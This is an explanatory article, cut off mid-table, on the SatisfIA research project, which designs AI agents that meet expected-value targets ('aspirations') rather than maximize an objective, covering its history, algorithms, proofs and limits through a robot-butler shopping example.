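# SatisfIA: Jobst Heitzig's project on AI agents that meet targets instead of maximizing

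## What was SatisfIA, and why design an agent that does not maximize?

SatisfIA is a research project on the design of AI agents, programs that choose their own actions to carry out a task. In the usual theory, an agent has an objective function, a formula that gives every possible outcome a number, and tries to make that number as large as possible. SatisfIA's agents instead receive a constraint on what should happen, such as "buy 21 apples on average", which the team calls an aspiration. The project's website illustrates its ambition with a powerful system whose task would be to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering world economic output, rather than to maximize some complicated function of temperature and output. The research itself concerns planning in small models that the agent knows completely.

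### People and history

Jobst Heitzig leads the project from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. He is a mathematician who works on game theory, collective decision making, international coalition formation and climate research. The project grew out of his work in 2023 with Clément Dumas, who was then in the final year of a bachelor's degree and spent a two-month internship at the institute. Dumas's page on the internship, *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), lists a blog post, an academic report and a code repository as its results. The two started with reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. They altered standard algorithms such as Q-learning so that the agent would aim for a set level of reward, called an aspiration. They soon ran into problems that came more from the learning algorithms than from the use of aspirations.

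*SatisfIA* (2023), Heitzig's call for volunteers in November 2023, still described a project based mostly on reinforcement learning. Its example was a robot butler told to make 100–150 ml of tea at 70–80°C, in at most ten minutes and for at most a dollar, with at least a 95% chance of success. By the following spring the project had moved to planning, where the agent is given a model of its task and uses it to calculate what to do. Comments from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and proposals for AI systems with provable safety properties had prompted Heitzig to make the change. He adapted existing planning algorithms to work with aspirations, and the team found that this worked much better.

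SatisfIA recruited through AI Safety Camp, a part-time program in which volunteers join research projects. In spring 2024 it also ran under SPAR, a similar program that pairs newcomers with mentors, and about a dozen people worked on it for a few hours a week. The project had almost no funding. The École normale supérieure in Paris was also a partner.

The team first published its ideas in four posts on April 28, 2024, on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research appears. Jacobs, Fischer, Heitzig and Simon Dima wrote the opening post, *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction* (2024). Fischer and Heitzig wrote the one on the formal framework and the basic algorithm, and Heitzig alone wrote the one on performance and safety criteria. Heitzig, Joss Oliver, Thomas Finn and Dima wrote the short closing post, *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* (2024). On May 7 Jacobs posted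 a long summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, and on July 15 a jointly written appendix to the LessWrong series appeared, on the damage that misaligned optimization can do. In August Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and Oliver published an academic paper, *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024). Dima was then at the École normale supérieure, and Fischer and Oliver were independent researchers in Cologne and London.

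### The vocabulary, on a shopping trip

A recurring example in the posts is a household whose robot butler buys apples. The household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep about five in reserve, so when x apples are left, it asks for 21 + (5 − x). If three are left, the butler should buy 23. The butler does not have to buy exactly that many every time, because surpluses and shortfalls roughly cancel over many weeks.

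In a simpler example, the market sells apples in packs of three, and the butler can buy one pack or two. It can walk there, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it to the market before closing time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings it home with nothing. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a task by its states (at home, at the market), its actions (walk, ride, buy) and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. The agent's MDP of its task is its world model, and the project assumes that someone has supplied a correct one.

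The evaluation metric is the quantity the task is about, here the household's stock of apples. The team does not assume that more of it is better, and the metric could equally be body weight or room temperature. Delta is the change in the metric in one step, such as +3 when the butler buys a pack or −1 when the butler loses an apple. Total is the sum of the Deltas over the whole trip. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. For example, the policy "walk to the market, then toss a coin to decide between buying one pack and two" has an expected Total of ½ · 3 + ½ · 6 = 4.5 apples.

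Standard reinforcement learning uses the same arithmetic but calls Delta the reward and Total the return. A maximizing agent uses these numbers differently, looking for the action with the highest predicted value of its objective function. If the objective is apples, a maximizing butler walks to the market and buys two packs, and it would buy a thousand if the market had that many and it could carry them.

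A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set minimum. Told to bring at least 4.5 apples on average, it may toss a coin to choose between one pack of three and two packs, but it may also buy two packs every time, so it may still maximize. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015, needs a base distribution of actions, such as what human shoppers ordinarily do. It ranks these actions by expected return and picks at random from a top fraction, say the best 10%. An agent whose aspiration is exactly 4.5 apples cannot buy two packs on every trip, because its average would be too high.

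The team's definition of a maximizer, which matters for the later debate, counts an agent as one only if its algorithm takes an objective function as input and searches for the action that makes the function largest. The definition refers to the algorithm because, for any behavior, someone can write down afterwards a function that the behavior maximizes, by giving the action the agent took a score of one and every other action zero. A definition based on behavior alone would therefore count every agent as a maximizer.

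### The argument against maximizing

The *Informal introduction* starts from two worries. The first, which the post does not defend, is that the world may build artificial general intelligence whether or not that is wise. The second is that it may be impossible to give such a system an objective function that is safe to maximize. The post gives four reasons for the second worry, and some are much stronger than others.

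First, there may be no function that is safe to maximize. Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral truths, and welfare economists have a similar dispute about combining the interests of different people. If there are no universally agreeable answers, no formula can contain them. That alone would not prove that maximizing is always dangerous, since a function might be safe to maximize without settling every moral question, and the post does not try to rule this out.

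Even if a safe function exists, people may not find it in time, judging by humanity's centuries of failed attempts to agree on its values. Someone would then have to turn the right theory into a formula that a machine can evaluate in reasonable time, and a formula that fully captured human values might be too complex for that.

The last reason is that engineers can write down an objective and still end up with an agent that pursues something else. The more complicated the objective, the harder this is to check. But the problem is not specific to maximizing, since a training process that fails to instill an objective function could equally fail to instill an aspiration. The team addresses it with a separate requirement that people write the decision algorithm by hand.

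The four reasons show only that the objective will be imperfect. The case against maximizing also requires the premise that a powerful agent does great harm when it maximizes a slightly wrong function. Heitzig argues that powerful agents can bring about very bad states of the world if they optimize for something not almost perfectly aligned with human welfare. Since nobody can specify welfare well enough, he concludes that no powerful agent should optimize for any objective. He considers this rule necessary for safety but not sufficient.

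People usually support the extra premise with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The SatisfIA website cites Goodhart's law as an argument against satisficing as well as maximizing. But an aspiration also turns a measure into a target, so the defensible claim is only that aiming for a moderate value of an imperfect measure does less damage than pushing the measure to its extreme.

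### Two toy models of misaligned optimization

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) had already examined this claim theoretically. It models a principal who gives an agent only a partial description of the principal's goals in a world of limited resources. Under a certain condition on that world, an agent that keeps maximizing the incomplete objective eventually lowers the principal's true utility. The SatisfIA appendix of July 2024 added two more models, both simple enough to run on a laptop.

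In the first, an agent shops for a household with a fixed budget and k goods on sale. The household's true utility is u = Σ cⱼ log xⱼ, where xⱼ is the amount of good j and cⱼ is how much the household values it. The best plan is to spend on each good in proportion to its value: if C is the sum of all the cⱼ, good j gets the share cⱼ/C of the budget. The agent, however, has only estimates ĉⱼ, with sum Ĉ, and so it spends the share ĉⱼ/Ĉ. The utility lost is

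L = Σ cⱼ log[(cⱼ/C) / (ĉⱼ/Ĉ)],

which is C times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another.

The appendix illustrates this with two goods whose true values are 3 and 6 and whose estimated values are 0.2 and 1.2. The household would want a third of the money spent on good A, but the agent spends only a seventh. The loss is 3 log(7/3) + 6 log(7/9), or about 1.03, which is as bad for the household as losing about 11% of its budget. If the estimate for a good falls towards zero, the loss grows without limit. The team presents this as a picture of a forgotten value, but the result depends largely on the choice of a logarithm, which makes having none of a good infinitely bad by assumption.

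For the average case, the team drew the values and the errors from log-normal distributions, where η sets how much the goods differ in value and σ sets how far off the estimates are. The expected loss is roughly k · (σ²/2) · e^(η²/2), so tripling σ multiplies the loss by nine.

Bad estimates make some loss unavoidable, so a loss alone does not show that maximizing is the wrong response to them. To test whether it is, the team generated many random ways of dividing the budget, ranked them from lowest to highest estimated utility, and calculated the average true utility at each rank. With σ = 1, average true utility rose all the way up the ranking. It was about −50 at rank 200 and about −37 at the top, so picking the highest-ranked option was best. With σ = 3, average true utility rose until about rank 950 and then fell sharply over the top 50, so an agent that always took the option at the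 95th percentile would have done better than a maximizer.

At σ = 3, a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of e³, or about 20, while at σ = 1 the factor is less than three. So in this model, maximizing backfires only when the agent's estimates of the household's values are very bad. The effect was also stronger with few goods and with goods of similar value. The team thinks an agent with correct beliefs about η and σ would discount its estimates and show no such effect, though one with wrong beliefs about them still might.

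The second model is closer to how developers train current systems on human preferences, using comparisons between examples. A person cares about five quantities, each between −1 and 1, and the true utility is a random polynomial of degree three in each of them, multiplied by a factor that makes utility zero at the boundaries. The person ranks 20 example states, with small errors. The agent fits the simplest polynomial it can find that agrees with the ranking, and the team compares the fitted utility with the true utility on 1,000 new states.

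Over 100 runs, the state that the agent's fitted function ranked first was among the true best 100 in about a quarter of cases and among the worst 200 in roughly another quarter. A random choice would reach the best 100 only 10% of the time, so the agent did much better than random there. By chance, 20% of random choices would land in the worst 200, and with 100 runs, a gap between 20% and 25% is about what chance alone produces. The team's description of the result as worse than random is therefore too strong. The fitted polynomial also has up to 1,024 coefficients, and 20 ranked examples can determine very few of them. The model does illustrate how little protection a high score gives when the agent has inferred its objective from so few examples.

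In both models, it is better to stop short of the maximum when the objective is badly wrong. Neither model includes an aspiration-based agent, and the shopping result could equally be used to argue for a quantilizer.

### Working hypotheses

The project's design starts from six working hypotheses. The *Informal introduction* asks readers to adopt them as premises, adding that "you don't need to believe them". The leading hypothesis restates the argument above as a prohibition, saying that nobody should allow an AGI to maximize any function of the world's state or history. This still allows an agent to maximize, for example, the randomness of its own policy within limits, since that is a property of the policy and not of the world. The team acknowledges that an agent that maximizes nothing might still cause another system to maximize something, but leaves that problem outside the project.

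The project also requires people to hard-code the decision algorithm. If it emerged from training, no one could know in advance what it would do or prove anything about it. The agent therefore has two separate parts, a world model that predicts and a decision algorithm that chooses, and only the world model may eventually be learned. This excludes a single large neural network that takes in observations and outputs actions.

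In today's language-model agents, a trained network chooses the actions, so a guarantee for SatisfIA's algorithm does not apply to them. To use the algorithm, developers would have to limit the network to prediction and have a short, readable program choose the actions. The team knew that current systems lacked this structure, and noted that some leading figures in AI were pushing for modular designs.

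The team chose to study planning before learning. It acknowledges that no real agent will have a perfect model of the world, but assumes one at first because this simplifies the mathematics and makes problems in the decision algorithm easier to see without added problems from learning.

The team also hypothesizes that useful safety criteria exist that depend little on particular human values. Candidates include how much an action changes the environment, how novel the behavior is, and how much power the agent gains to alter the world drastically. The approach depends heavily on this hypothesis because many policies can usually meet the same aspiration, and the agent needs a way to choose harmless ones. If that required a full account of human values, the original difficulty would return.

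The two remaining hypotheses are that designers can and should guarantee some aspects of an agent's behavior, and that the algorithms must stay tractable. The number of policies grows very quickly with the size of the task. With three actions and only 20 states, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. An algorithm that had to check a large share of them would be too slow to be useful. The team hoped to avoid this with recursive formulas like the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it.

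In April 2024 the team said it was still exploring and had some preliminary insights, but no "clear conclusions at this point". Its members disagreed about what they had found. The paper that Dima and colleagues published in August makes more definite claims, but only about finite MDPs in which the agent can never return to a state it has left.

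## How can an agent be guaranteed to hit a target on average?

An agent with a correct model of its task can easily hit a target on average. Doing so without extreme behavior is harder. In *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, Fischer and Heitzig begin with a solution that does the job but that they reject as unsafe. The agent calculates two policies, one that makes the expected Total as large as possible and one that makes it as small as possible. It draws lots once, at the start, and follows the winning policy to the end. If the two policies have expected Totals Vmax and Vmin and the target is e, the maximizing policy must win with probability

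p = (e − Vmin) / (Vmax − Vmin).

Suppose the butler from the shopping example can also stay at home. The fewest apples it can bring back is zero and the most is six. To meet a target of 2.5 apples, it would walk to the market and buy two packs with probability 5/12, and otherwise stay at home. The average is 5/12 · 6 = 2.5. A lottery like this between the minimizing and maximizing policies can meet any target from Vmin to Vmax, the lowest and highest averages any policy can achieve. No policy can meet a target outside that range.

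Fischer and Heitzig illustrate why the lottery is unacceptable with an agent whose task is to restore the pre-industrial climate, as measured by global mean temperature. The agent might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the expected temperature exactly matches the pre-industrial one.

The agent could instead draw lots again at every step, choosing the most maximizing action with a fixed probability q and the most minimizing action otherwise. Some value of q gives the correct average, since the average moves continuously from Vmin to Vmax as q rises from 0 to 1. Fischer and Heitzig object that it is unclear how to find that value, but this is fairly easy in a small, known model. For the shopping trip, the agent has to solve 3q + 3q² = 2.5, which gives a q of about 0.54. In longer tasks, it could narrow q down by trying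 values in the model. The correct setting can, however, be far from what intuition suggests. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, the post on Dumas's 2023 internship, has a small example in which the agent aims, at every step, for a fixed fraction λ of the way from its worst option to its best. It earns 20λ² on average, so aiming halfway brings only a quarter of the maximum. The more serious objection to drawing lots at every step is that the agent then always takes an extreme action.

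### Feasibility intervals

The method that Fischer and Heitzig recommend still uses the two extreme policies, but mainly to measure what is possible. For every state s, the agent calculates the largest expected Total it could still collect from there, Vmax(s). For every action a in that state, it calculates the largest expected Total it could collect if it took that action first, Qmax(s, a). Each quantity depends on the other:

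Vmax(s) = the largest Qmax(s, a) among the available actions

Qmax(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [Δ(s, a, s′) + Vmax(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of each, and Δ is the expected Delta on the way there. Vmax(s) is the largest Qmax(s, a) of any action a available in state s. Qmax(s, a) is the average, over the states the action may lead to, of what the agent gains on the way plus the most it can expect to gain afterwards. Vmax is zero at the end of the task because nothing more can happen, so the agent can work backwards from there. A second pair of equations, with "smallest" in place of "largest", gives Vmin and Qmin. The range from Vmin(s) to Vmax(s) is the state's feasibility interval, and the range from Qmin(s, a) to Qmax(s, a) is the action's.

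For the shopping trip, where public transport (say, a bus) reaches the market in time with probability 2/3, the intervals are these:

| Where the butler is | What it does | Feasibility interval |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Buys one pack | 3 to 3 |
| Market | Buys two packs | 6 to 6 |
| Market | Has not yet chosen | 3 to 6 |
| Home | Walks | 3 to 6 |
| Home | Takes the bus | 2 to 4 |
| Home | Stays | 0 to 0 |
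| Home | Has not yet chosen | 0 to 6 |

The bus interval runs from 2 to 4 because two thirds of three apples is 2 and two thirds of six is 4.

Working backwards in this way takes little computation, because the agent considers each combination of state, action and next state and never compares whole policies. With three actions and 20 states, there are at most 1,200 such combinations, compared with the 3.5 billion deterministic policies mentioned earlier.

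### Algorithm 1

Fischer and Heitzig's basic method, Algorithm 1, starts with a target in the first state's feasibility interval. The agent's target in a state is called its state-aspiration, e. At each state, the agent takes the following steps.

1. For every action, it sets an action-aspiration, the target it would hold if it took that action. If e lies inside the action's feasibility interval, the action-aspiration is simply e. If not, the agent clips e to the nearest end of the interval.
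2. It picks an under-achieving action, whose action-aspiration e⁻ is at most e, and an over-achieving action, whose action-aspiration e⁺ is at least e. The same action may serve as both.
3. It calculates p = (e − e⁻) / (e⁺ − e⁻). If e⁻ and e⁺ are equal, any probability will do, and the convention is ½.
4. It takes the over-achieving action with probability p and the under-achieving one otherwise.
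5. It sees which state it has reached and rescales the target. If the action-aspiration was, say, a quarter of the way up the action's feasibility interval, the new state-aspiration is a quarter of the way up the new state's interval.

Suitable actions for step 2 always exist. The action that leads to the lowest possible Total has an interval that begins at Vmin(s), so its clipped target cannot be above e. Likewise, the clipped target of the action that leads to the highest possible Total cannot be below e. The algorithm lets the agent pick any suitable pair, and the project aimed to use that freedom for safety. Fischer and Heitzig ask only that the agent assess each action separately, since comparing all pairs would take too long when there are many actions.

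Suppose the butler is at home with a target of 2.5 apples. Walking brings at least three apples on average, so its action-aspiration is 3. The bus keeps the target of 2.5 because its interval contains that value, and staying at home has an action-aspiration of 0. If the butler picks staying as the under-achieving action and walking as the over-achieving one, it walks with probability p = 2.5/3 = 5/6 and stays at home with probability 1/6. If it walks, its target at the market is 3, which it can meet only by buying exactly one pack. It therefore gets 5/6 · 3 = 2.5 apples on average.

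If the butler instead picks the bus as its over-achieving action, then e⁺ = 2.5 and p = 1, so it is certain to take the bus. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the bus arrives in time, the new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. The butler meets it by buying two packs with probability ¼ and one pack with probability ¾. If the bus is late, the butler is back at home with a target of 0. The average is 2/3 · 3.75 + 1/3 · 0 = 2.5.

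With a target of 3.5, walking and taking the bus would both be exactly on target, so the butler could choose between them by tossing any coin, fair or biased. If it walked, its target at the market would still be 3.5. If it took the bus, its target on arrival would be 5.25, and two thirds of 5.25 is 3.5.

The rise from 2.5 to 3.75 compensates for the days when the bus is late. An agent that only subtracted what it had received from its target would not make this adjustment. Since a bus ride brings no apples, such a butler would reach the market with a target of 2.5 and buy one pack of three, the fewest it could buy. Over many trips it would average only two apples. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* gives an example in which subtraction makes the agent overshoot. The target is 10, and chance decides whether the first step brings 15 or leaves the agent able to finish on exactly 10. If it receives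 15, subtraction changes its target to −5, but no action can bring the Total back down, so the agent averages 12.5. When the next state is certain, rescaling and subtracting give the same answer.

### Why the average comes out right

Fischer and Heitzig prove that Algorithm 1 always meets its target in expectation. The proof works backwards from the end of the task, like the calculation of the intervals. At the end, the only feasible target is zero, and the agent collects zero from there on. For each earlier state, they assume that the agent meets its target from every possible next state, which leaves two things to check.

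The first concerns the step from an action to the next state. The agent uses the same relative position, λ, in every state that the action may lead to. So its expected Total after the action is

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [Δ(s, a, s′) + Vmin(s′) + λ · (Vmax(s′) − Vmin(s′))].

By the equations for Qmin and Qmax, this equals Qmin(s, a) + λ · (Qmax(s, a) − Qmin(s, a)), which is the action-aspiration. In the bus example, averaging the points a quarter of the way up each interval gives the point a quarter of the way up the averaged interval. The rescaling rule doesn't use the actual Delta because the difference between the action's interval and the next state's interval already accounts for it.

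The formula for p is enough for the step from a state to its actions, because it makes (1 − p) · e⁻ + p · e⁺ equal to e. Both steps preserve the target, so the agent meets it from every state, including the first.

The proof assumes that the number of states is finite, that the agent can never return to a state it has left, and that the target is reachable at the start. A task with a deadline can meet the second condition if each state includes the time, since being at home at noon is then a different state from being at home at five. Fischer and Heitzig expect the idea to also work for tasks with loops or without an end, but they do not prove this.

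The remaining condition, a correct world model, is the hardest to meet outside a toy example. If the bus arrives in time on only half of all days, the butler that relies on it still sets a target of 3.75 at the market, and its average falls to about 1.9 apples. It cannot notice the error because its world model is fixed. The plan that mixes walking with staying at home would still average 2.5, so a particular error can affect two plans with the same guarantee very differently. Maximizing is less sensitive to errors in one respect. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* points out that a maximizer needs only to know which action is best, while an agent that rescales its target needs the values themselves to be accurate.

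### Algorithm 2: ranges instead of single values

A household rarely needs an average of exactly 23 apples. An average between 21 and 25 would do, and many more policies achieve it. They fill a volume in the space of all policies, and those that average exactly 23 form only a thin slice of it. Heitzig considered the extra room useful for safety because a policy that must be very precise is also very special. Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 3. Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals* therefore extended the method to target ranges.

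Algorithm 2 follows the same steps with ranges in place of numbers. For each action, the agent slides the state's target range by the smallest distance that brings it inside the action's feasibility interval. If the interval is too narrow to hold it, the whole interval becomes the action's range. The agent then picks an under-achieving and an over-achieving action by comparing midpoints. If m is the midpoint of the state's range and m⁻ and m⁺ are the midpoints for the two actions, the over-achieving action gets the probability

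p = (m − m⁻) / (m⁺ − m⁻).

Heitzig's posted formula has m⁻ in place of m⁺, which must be a slip because it would always mean dividing by zero. After acting, the agent rescales both ends of the range.

Suppose the butler should bring between 2 and 3 apples on average. Walking gets between 3 and 4 apples, and staying at home gets 0. The midpoints are 3.5 and 0, so to hit the target's midpoint of 2.5, the butler walks with probability 2.5/3.5 = 5/7. The resulting average lies between 5/7 · 3 and 5/7 · 4, or about 2.14 and 2.86, which is within the target range.

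This is only certain because no action's range may be wider than the state's. When two actions are mixed, the choice of p centers the mixed range on the state's midpoint. The width of the mixed range is a weighted average of the two actions' widths, so it can't exceed the state's width, and the mixed range must fit inside the state's. If the butler had used the full interval from 3 to 6 for walking, with midpoint 4.5, it would have walked with probability 5/9, and the average could have been anywhere from 1.67 to 3.33.

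Algorithm 2 guarantees that the expected Total lands in the range. The same backward argument shows that it lands exactly on the midpoint of the original range, because p always matches midpoints and rescaling preserves them. Using a range instead of a single value can lead to different action-aspirations, but the average stays at the midpoint. The August 2024 paper's method for a single metric lets the average vary within the range. Dima and colleagues explain that the agent first picks an action freely, then mixes in just enough of a counteracting action from the other side of the target to keep the average within the range. If the butler freely picked walking, it could walk with probability ¾ instead of 5/7, because ¾ · 4 = 3 is still allowed.

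Satisficing is the special case in which the upper end of the target range is the most the agent could achieve, so the instruction amounts to "at least this much on average". Given a range from 4.5 to 6 apples, an ordinary satisficer might still maximize, but Algorithm 2 aims for the midpoint and averages 5.25. In the later method, too, an agent that starts as a satisficer might not remain one. Dima and colleagues note that the target range can shrink as the agent passes it from step to step, so its upper end may fall below the maximum still possible at a later state. From then on, the agent can no longer meet the target by simply maximizing.

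Ranges also suit goals about success and failure. If reaching an acceptable final state counts as a Delta of one and anything else as zero, the expected Total is the probability of success. If an agent could succeed 99% of the time, an exact target of 95% would force it to fail more often than necessary. A range from 95% to the highest achievable probability avoids making failure a goal, although Algorithm 2 would still aim for 97%.

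### What the guarantee leaves open

Clipping can bring extreme behavior back. If the agent clips a target to the top of an action's interval and then takes that action, the rescaled target is also at the top of the next state's interval, and so on to the end of the task. Only maximizing can meet such a target, so the agent acts as a maximizer. If it clips the target to the bottom, it acts as a minimizer, as happened when the butler walked with a target of 3 and had to buy the smaller amount. This is harmless with apples. But if the agent were controlling global temperature and all its available actions missed the target, it would have to either overshoot and then cool as hard as it could, or undershoot and then heat as hard as it could.

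The agent could avoid some of this by rescaling the target for each action as well, instead of clipping it. Fischer and Heitzig decided against rescaling here because the Total would then vary more than necessary. In their example, an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and should end up with one. It always buys one apple if it uses clipping, but if it uses rescaling, it tosses a coin each day and ends up with zero, one or two apples with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼.

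Another remedy is to measure the intervals with two more moderate policies instead of the maximizing and minimizing ones. The butler could use "stay at home" and "walk and buy one pack", with both policies telling it to buy one pack if it were at the market. A target of 2.5 would still be feasible, and the butler would never buy two packs, but it could no longer accept a target above three apples. Someone would also have to supply policies known to be moderate, which is easy for apples and much harder for a task that nobody has done before.

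Without such substitutes, the agent has to calculate the maximizing policy to know its range. This does not make it a maximizer by the project's definition, because the glossary in the *Informal introduction* defines a maximizer as an agent that also outputs the maximizing action. But if a user sets the target to the top of the range, the agent will follow the maximizing policy it has already calculated.

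The guarantee also concerns only the average. All three ways of buying 2.5 apples satisfy it:

| Plan | Chance of 0 apples | Chance of 3 | Chance of 6 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lottery between the extremes | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 3.0 |
| Walk or stay at home | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Take the bus | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.1 |

No single trip brings 2.5 apples, but this hardly matters for weekly shopping if the trips are independent enough and the error on each trip is limited. A task that happens only once has no later repetitions to offset an error. The lottery between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect would also hit its target on average, so any claim that Algorithm 1 is safer has to rest on how it chooses its actions, not on the theorem.

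## Does the method extend to several goals at once, and to agents that learn?

A shopper might want about ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each, which involves two metrics, pieces and euros. Combining them into a single score would require deciding how many euros a piece of fruit is worth. Dima and colleagues keep the metrics separate, so their agent tracks a vector of d expected Totals, one for each metric. Its aspiration is a region that this vector should fall into.

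The region must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable averages is also acceptable. If "about ten" means nine to eleven, the fruit target, written as (pieces, euros), has four corners: (9, 0), (11, 0), (11, 11) and (9, 9). The target still concerns only averages, so the butler may overpay on one trip if it compensates on others.

Goals about the probabilities of several events fit the same format, with one metric for each event. A user could ask for at least a 95% chance of being home by six and at most a 1% chance of breaking the eggs. The events need not be independent, but some policy must be able to satisfy both conditions.

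### Reference simplices

Two numbers are enough to describe the averages an agent can reach on one metric, but with two metrics these averages form a polygon, which can gain corners with every step of the task. Suppose every state offers two actions and every action has two possible outcomes. One step before the end, the reachable set is at most a line segment, with two ends. Two steps before the end it can have eight corners, and three steps before, 32. Tracking the exact shape soon takes too much computation.

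Dima and colleagues therefore use a simpler shape inside the true one. They choose d + 1 reference policies and, for each state, calculate the vector of expected Totals under each policy. These vectors are the corners of the state's reference simplex, which is a triangle for two metrics and a tetrahedron for three. Every point in it is feasible because the agent could randomize among the reference policies. Each action also has a reference simplex, whose corners are the expected Totals if the agent takes that action first and then follows one of the reference policies.

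Suppose the butler is at the market and the two metrics are the numbers of apples and pears bought. The reference policies are to buy nothing, a bag of four apples, or a bag of four pears, which yield (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The triangle with these corners contains every target that adds up to four pieces of fruit or fewer.

The simplification can exclude targets that the agent could meet. If the market also sold a box of three apples and three pears, an average of (2.5, 2.5) would be feasible but outside the triangle. Using the box as a reference in place of buying nothing would bring (2.5, 2.5) inside but leave (1, 1) outside, so the reference policies have to suit the target.

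### Choosing an action

As with a single metric, the agent first picks one action freely. It also picks d + 1 counteracting actions, one for each corner of the state's reference simplex. An action qualifies for a corner if its own simplex touches the line from the center of the target region to that corner. The action that the corresponding reference policy would take always qualifies.

The agent then gives each of these actions an action-aspiration by sliding a copy of the target region into the action's simplex and shrinking it if necessary. Finally, it uses linear programming to find the action probabilities that make the free action as likely as possible while keeping the mixture of action-aspirations inside the target region.

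Suppose the butler should bring home one apple and one pear on average, and its free choice is a mixed bag of two apples and one pear:

| Action | Yield (apples, pears) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed bag (free choice) | (2, 1) | 1/2 |
| Buy nothing | (0, 0) | 3/8 |
| Bag of apples | (4, 0) | 0 |
| Bag of pears | (0, 4) | 1/8 |

The mixed bag cannot have a probability above 1/2, since the butler would then bring more than one apple on average. At 1/2, it supplies an average of one apple and half a pear. The bag of four pears, chosen with probability 1/8, supplies the other half pear, since 1/8 · 4 = 1/2.

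A wider target allows the free action a higher probability. If anything from 0.5 to 1.5 is acceptable for each fruit, the butler can buy the mixed bag with probability 3/4 and nothing otherwise. It then averages 0.75 pears and 1.5 apples, the most the target allows. If the target were exactly (0, 0), the butler could never buy the mixed bag.

The linear program always has a solution because the center of the target lies inside the reference simplex. Each counteracting action shifts the average from the center towards a different corner, and some set of probabilities makes these shifts cancel. The program maximizes only a probability in the agent's own policy, which the project's working hypotheses permit.

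The *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* post of April 2024 sketched an earlier version without the free action, in which each reference policy maximized some weighted combination of the metrics. The August paper's method instead looks for policies whose expected Totals lie in suitable directions from the target.

### Passing the target on

After acting, the agent expresses its target as a weighted average of the corners of the action's simplex, then applies the same weights to the corners of the next state's simplex to get its new target. This generalizes the rescaling rule for a single metric, where the target keeps its relative position between the ends of an interval.

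Say the butler is at home with a target of (1, 1) and takes the bus, which reaches the market two times out of three. The corners of the bus triangle are (0, 0), (8/3, 0) and (0, 8/3), and the target has weight 1/4 on the first corner and 3/8 on each of the others. If the butler reaches the market, the same weights give a new target of (1.5, 1.5) there. If the bus is late, the new target is (0, 0). The probability-weighted average of the two new targets is again (1, 1).

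When the target is a region, the agent moves the region's center in this way and places a copy of the region around the new center. If the copy does not fit into the next state's simplex, the agent shrinks it. Cutting off the parts that stick out instead would preserve more freedom, but it can add up to d + 1 new sides at each step, and the number of corners can become very large.

The agent can also shrink the region on a schedule, removing the same share of the original volume at each step until a single point remains. A video in the paper's supplement shows an agent doing this over ten moves on a five-by-five grid with random values for two metrics. The final point was inside the original target square, but one episode cannot test a guarantee about averages.

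### Cost, and a conjecture

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent's expected Totals fall inside the original target region if the model is correct, the MDP is finite and has no loops, and the reference simplex contains the center of the region. The computation needed for the whole method grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. If the target region is itself a simplex, the bound on the computation needed to choose an action is proportional to the number of actions and to the fourth power of the number of metrics, so doubling the number of metrics multiplies the bound by 16.

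Other shapes can require much more computation. If a user gives each of d metrics its own range, the target is a box with 2^d corners. With ten metrics, the box has 1,024 corners, while a simplex has 11. The bound for general shapes grows with the number of corners, so it is not polynomial in d for boxes. The paper's own format for goals about several events produces such boxes.

The proofs also assume that the reference policies are already known. To find them, the agent picks a feasible point in the target region and a random direction. It works backwards through the model to build a policy whose expected Totals lie roughly in that direction from the point. It then repeats this, each time aiming away from the corners it has already found, until the corners surround the point.

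The team could not prove how many rounds this takes, but conjectures that the number grows in proportion to d. If the corners lay in completely random directions, the average would be exactly 2d + 1 rounds. For one metric this gives three, the same as the average number of coin tosses needed to see both heads and tails.

The team tested the search on random tree-shaped tasks with ten steps, two actions per state and two possible outcomes per action. In 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics d from one to eight, the average was always below 2d + 1. However, every Delta was a random number between 0 and 1, and every metric's target was 5, about what ten steps of aimless behavior would produce. A target near the edge of what is feasible would probably be harder to surround.

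The search also depends on the units of measurement. Counting money in cents instead of euros can lead to different reference policies, although this doesn't affect the rest of the construction.

Dima and colleagues wrote the paper for the 2024 conference on Algorithmic Decision Theory and revised it in February 2025. EconPapers lists no citations of it, but an economics index would miss much of the AI literature. Neither the supplement nor the public record of the software, *Code for ADT2024 paper* (2024), reports any experiments beyond the random trees and the grid episode.

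Realistic tasks can have far too many states even for a method whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of states. The *Outlook* post proposes dividing a complex task into subtasks on two or more levels. The butler might choose which shops to visit on one level and how to move through each shop on another. The post sketches this idea with a diagram of a two-level world model but gives no proof or experiment.

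### The learning experiments of 2023

Learning could also make larger tasks manageable, because the agent would not need a complete model in advance. Dumas and Heitzig had tried this before the project turned to planning. They started from Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the return it expects from each action in each state and corrects the entries as it gains experience. The experiments used deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network. Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, describes three variants:

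| Variant | What the agent learns | How it sets its target |
|---|---|---|
| Local relative aspiration (LRA) | One set of values for a fixed fraction λ | At every step, aims for the point λ of the way from its worst option to its best |
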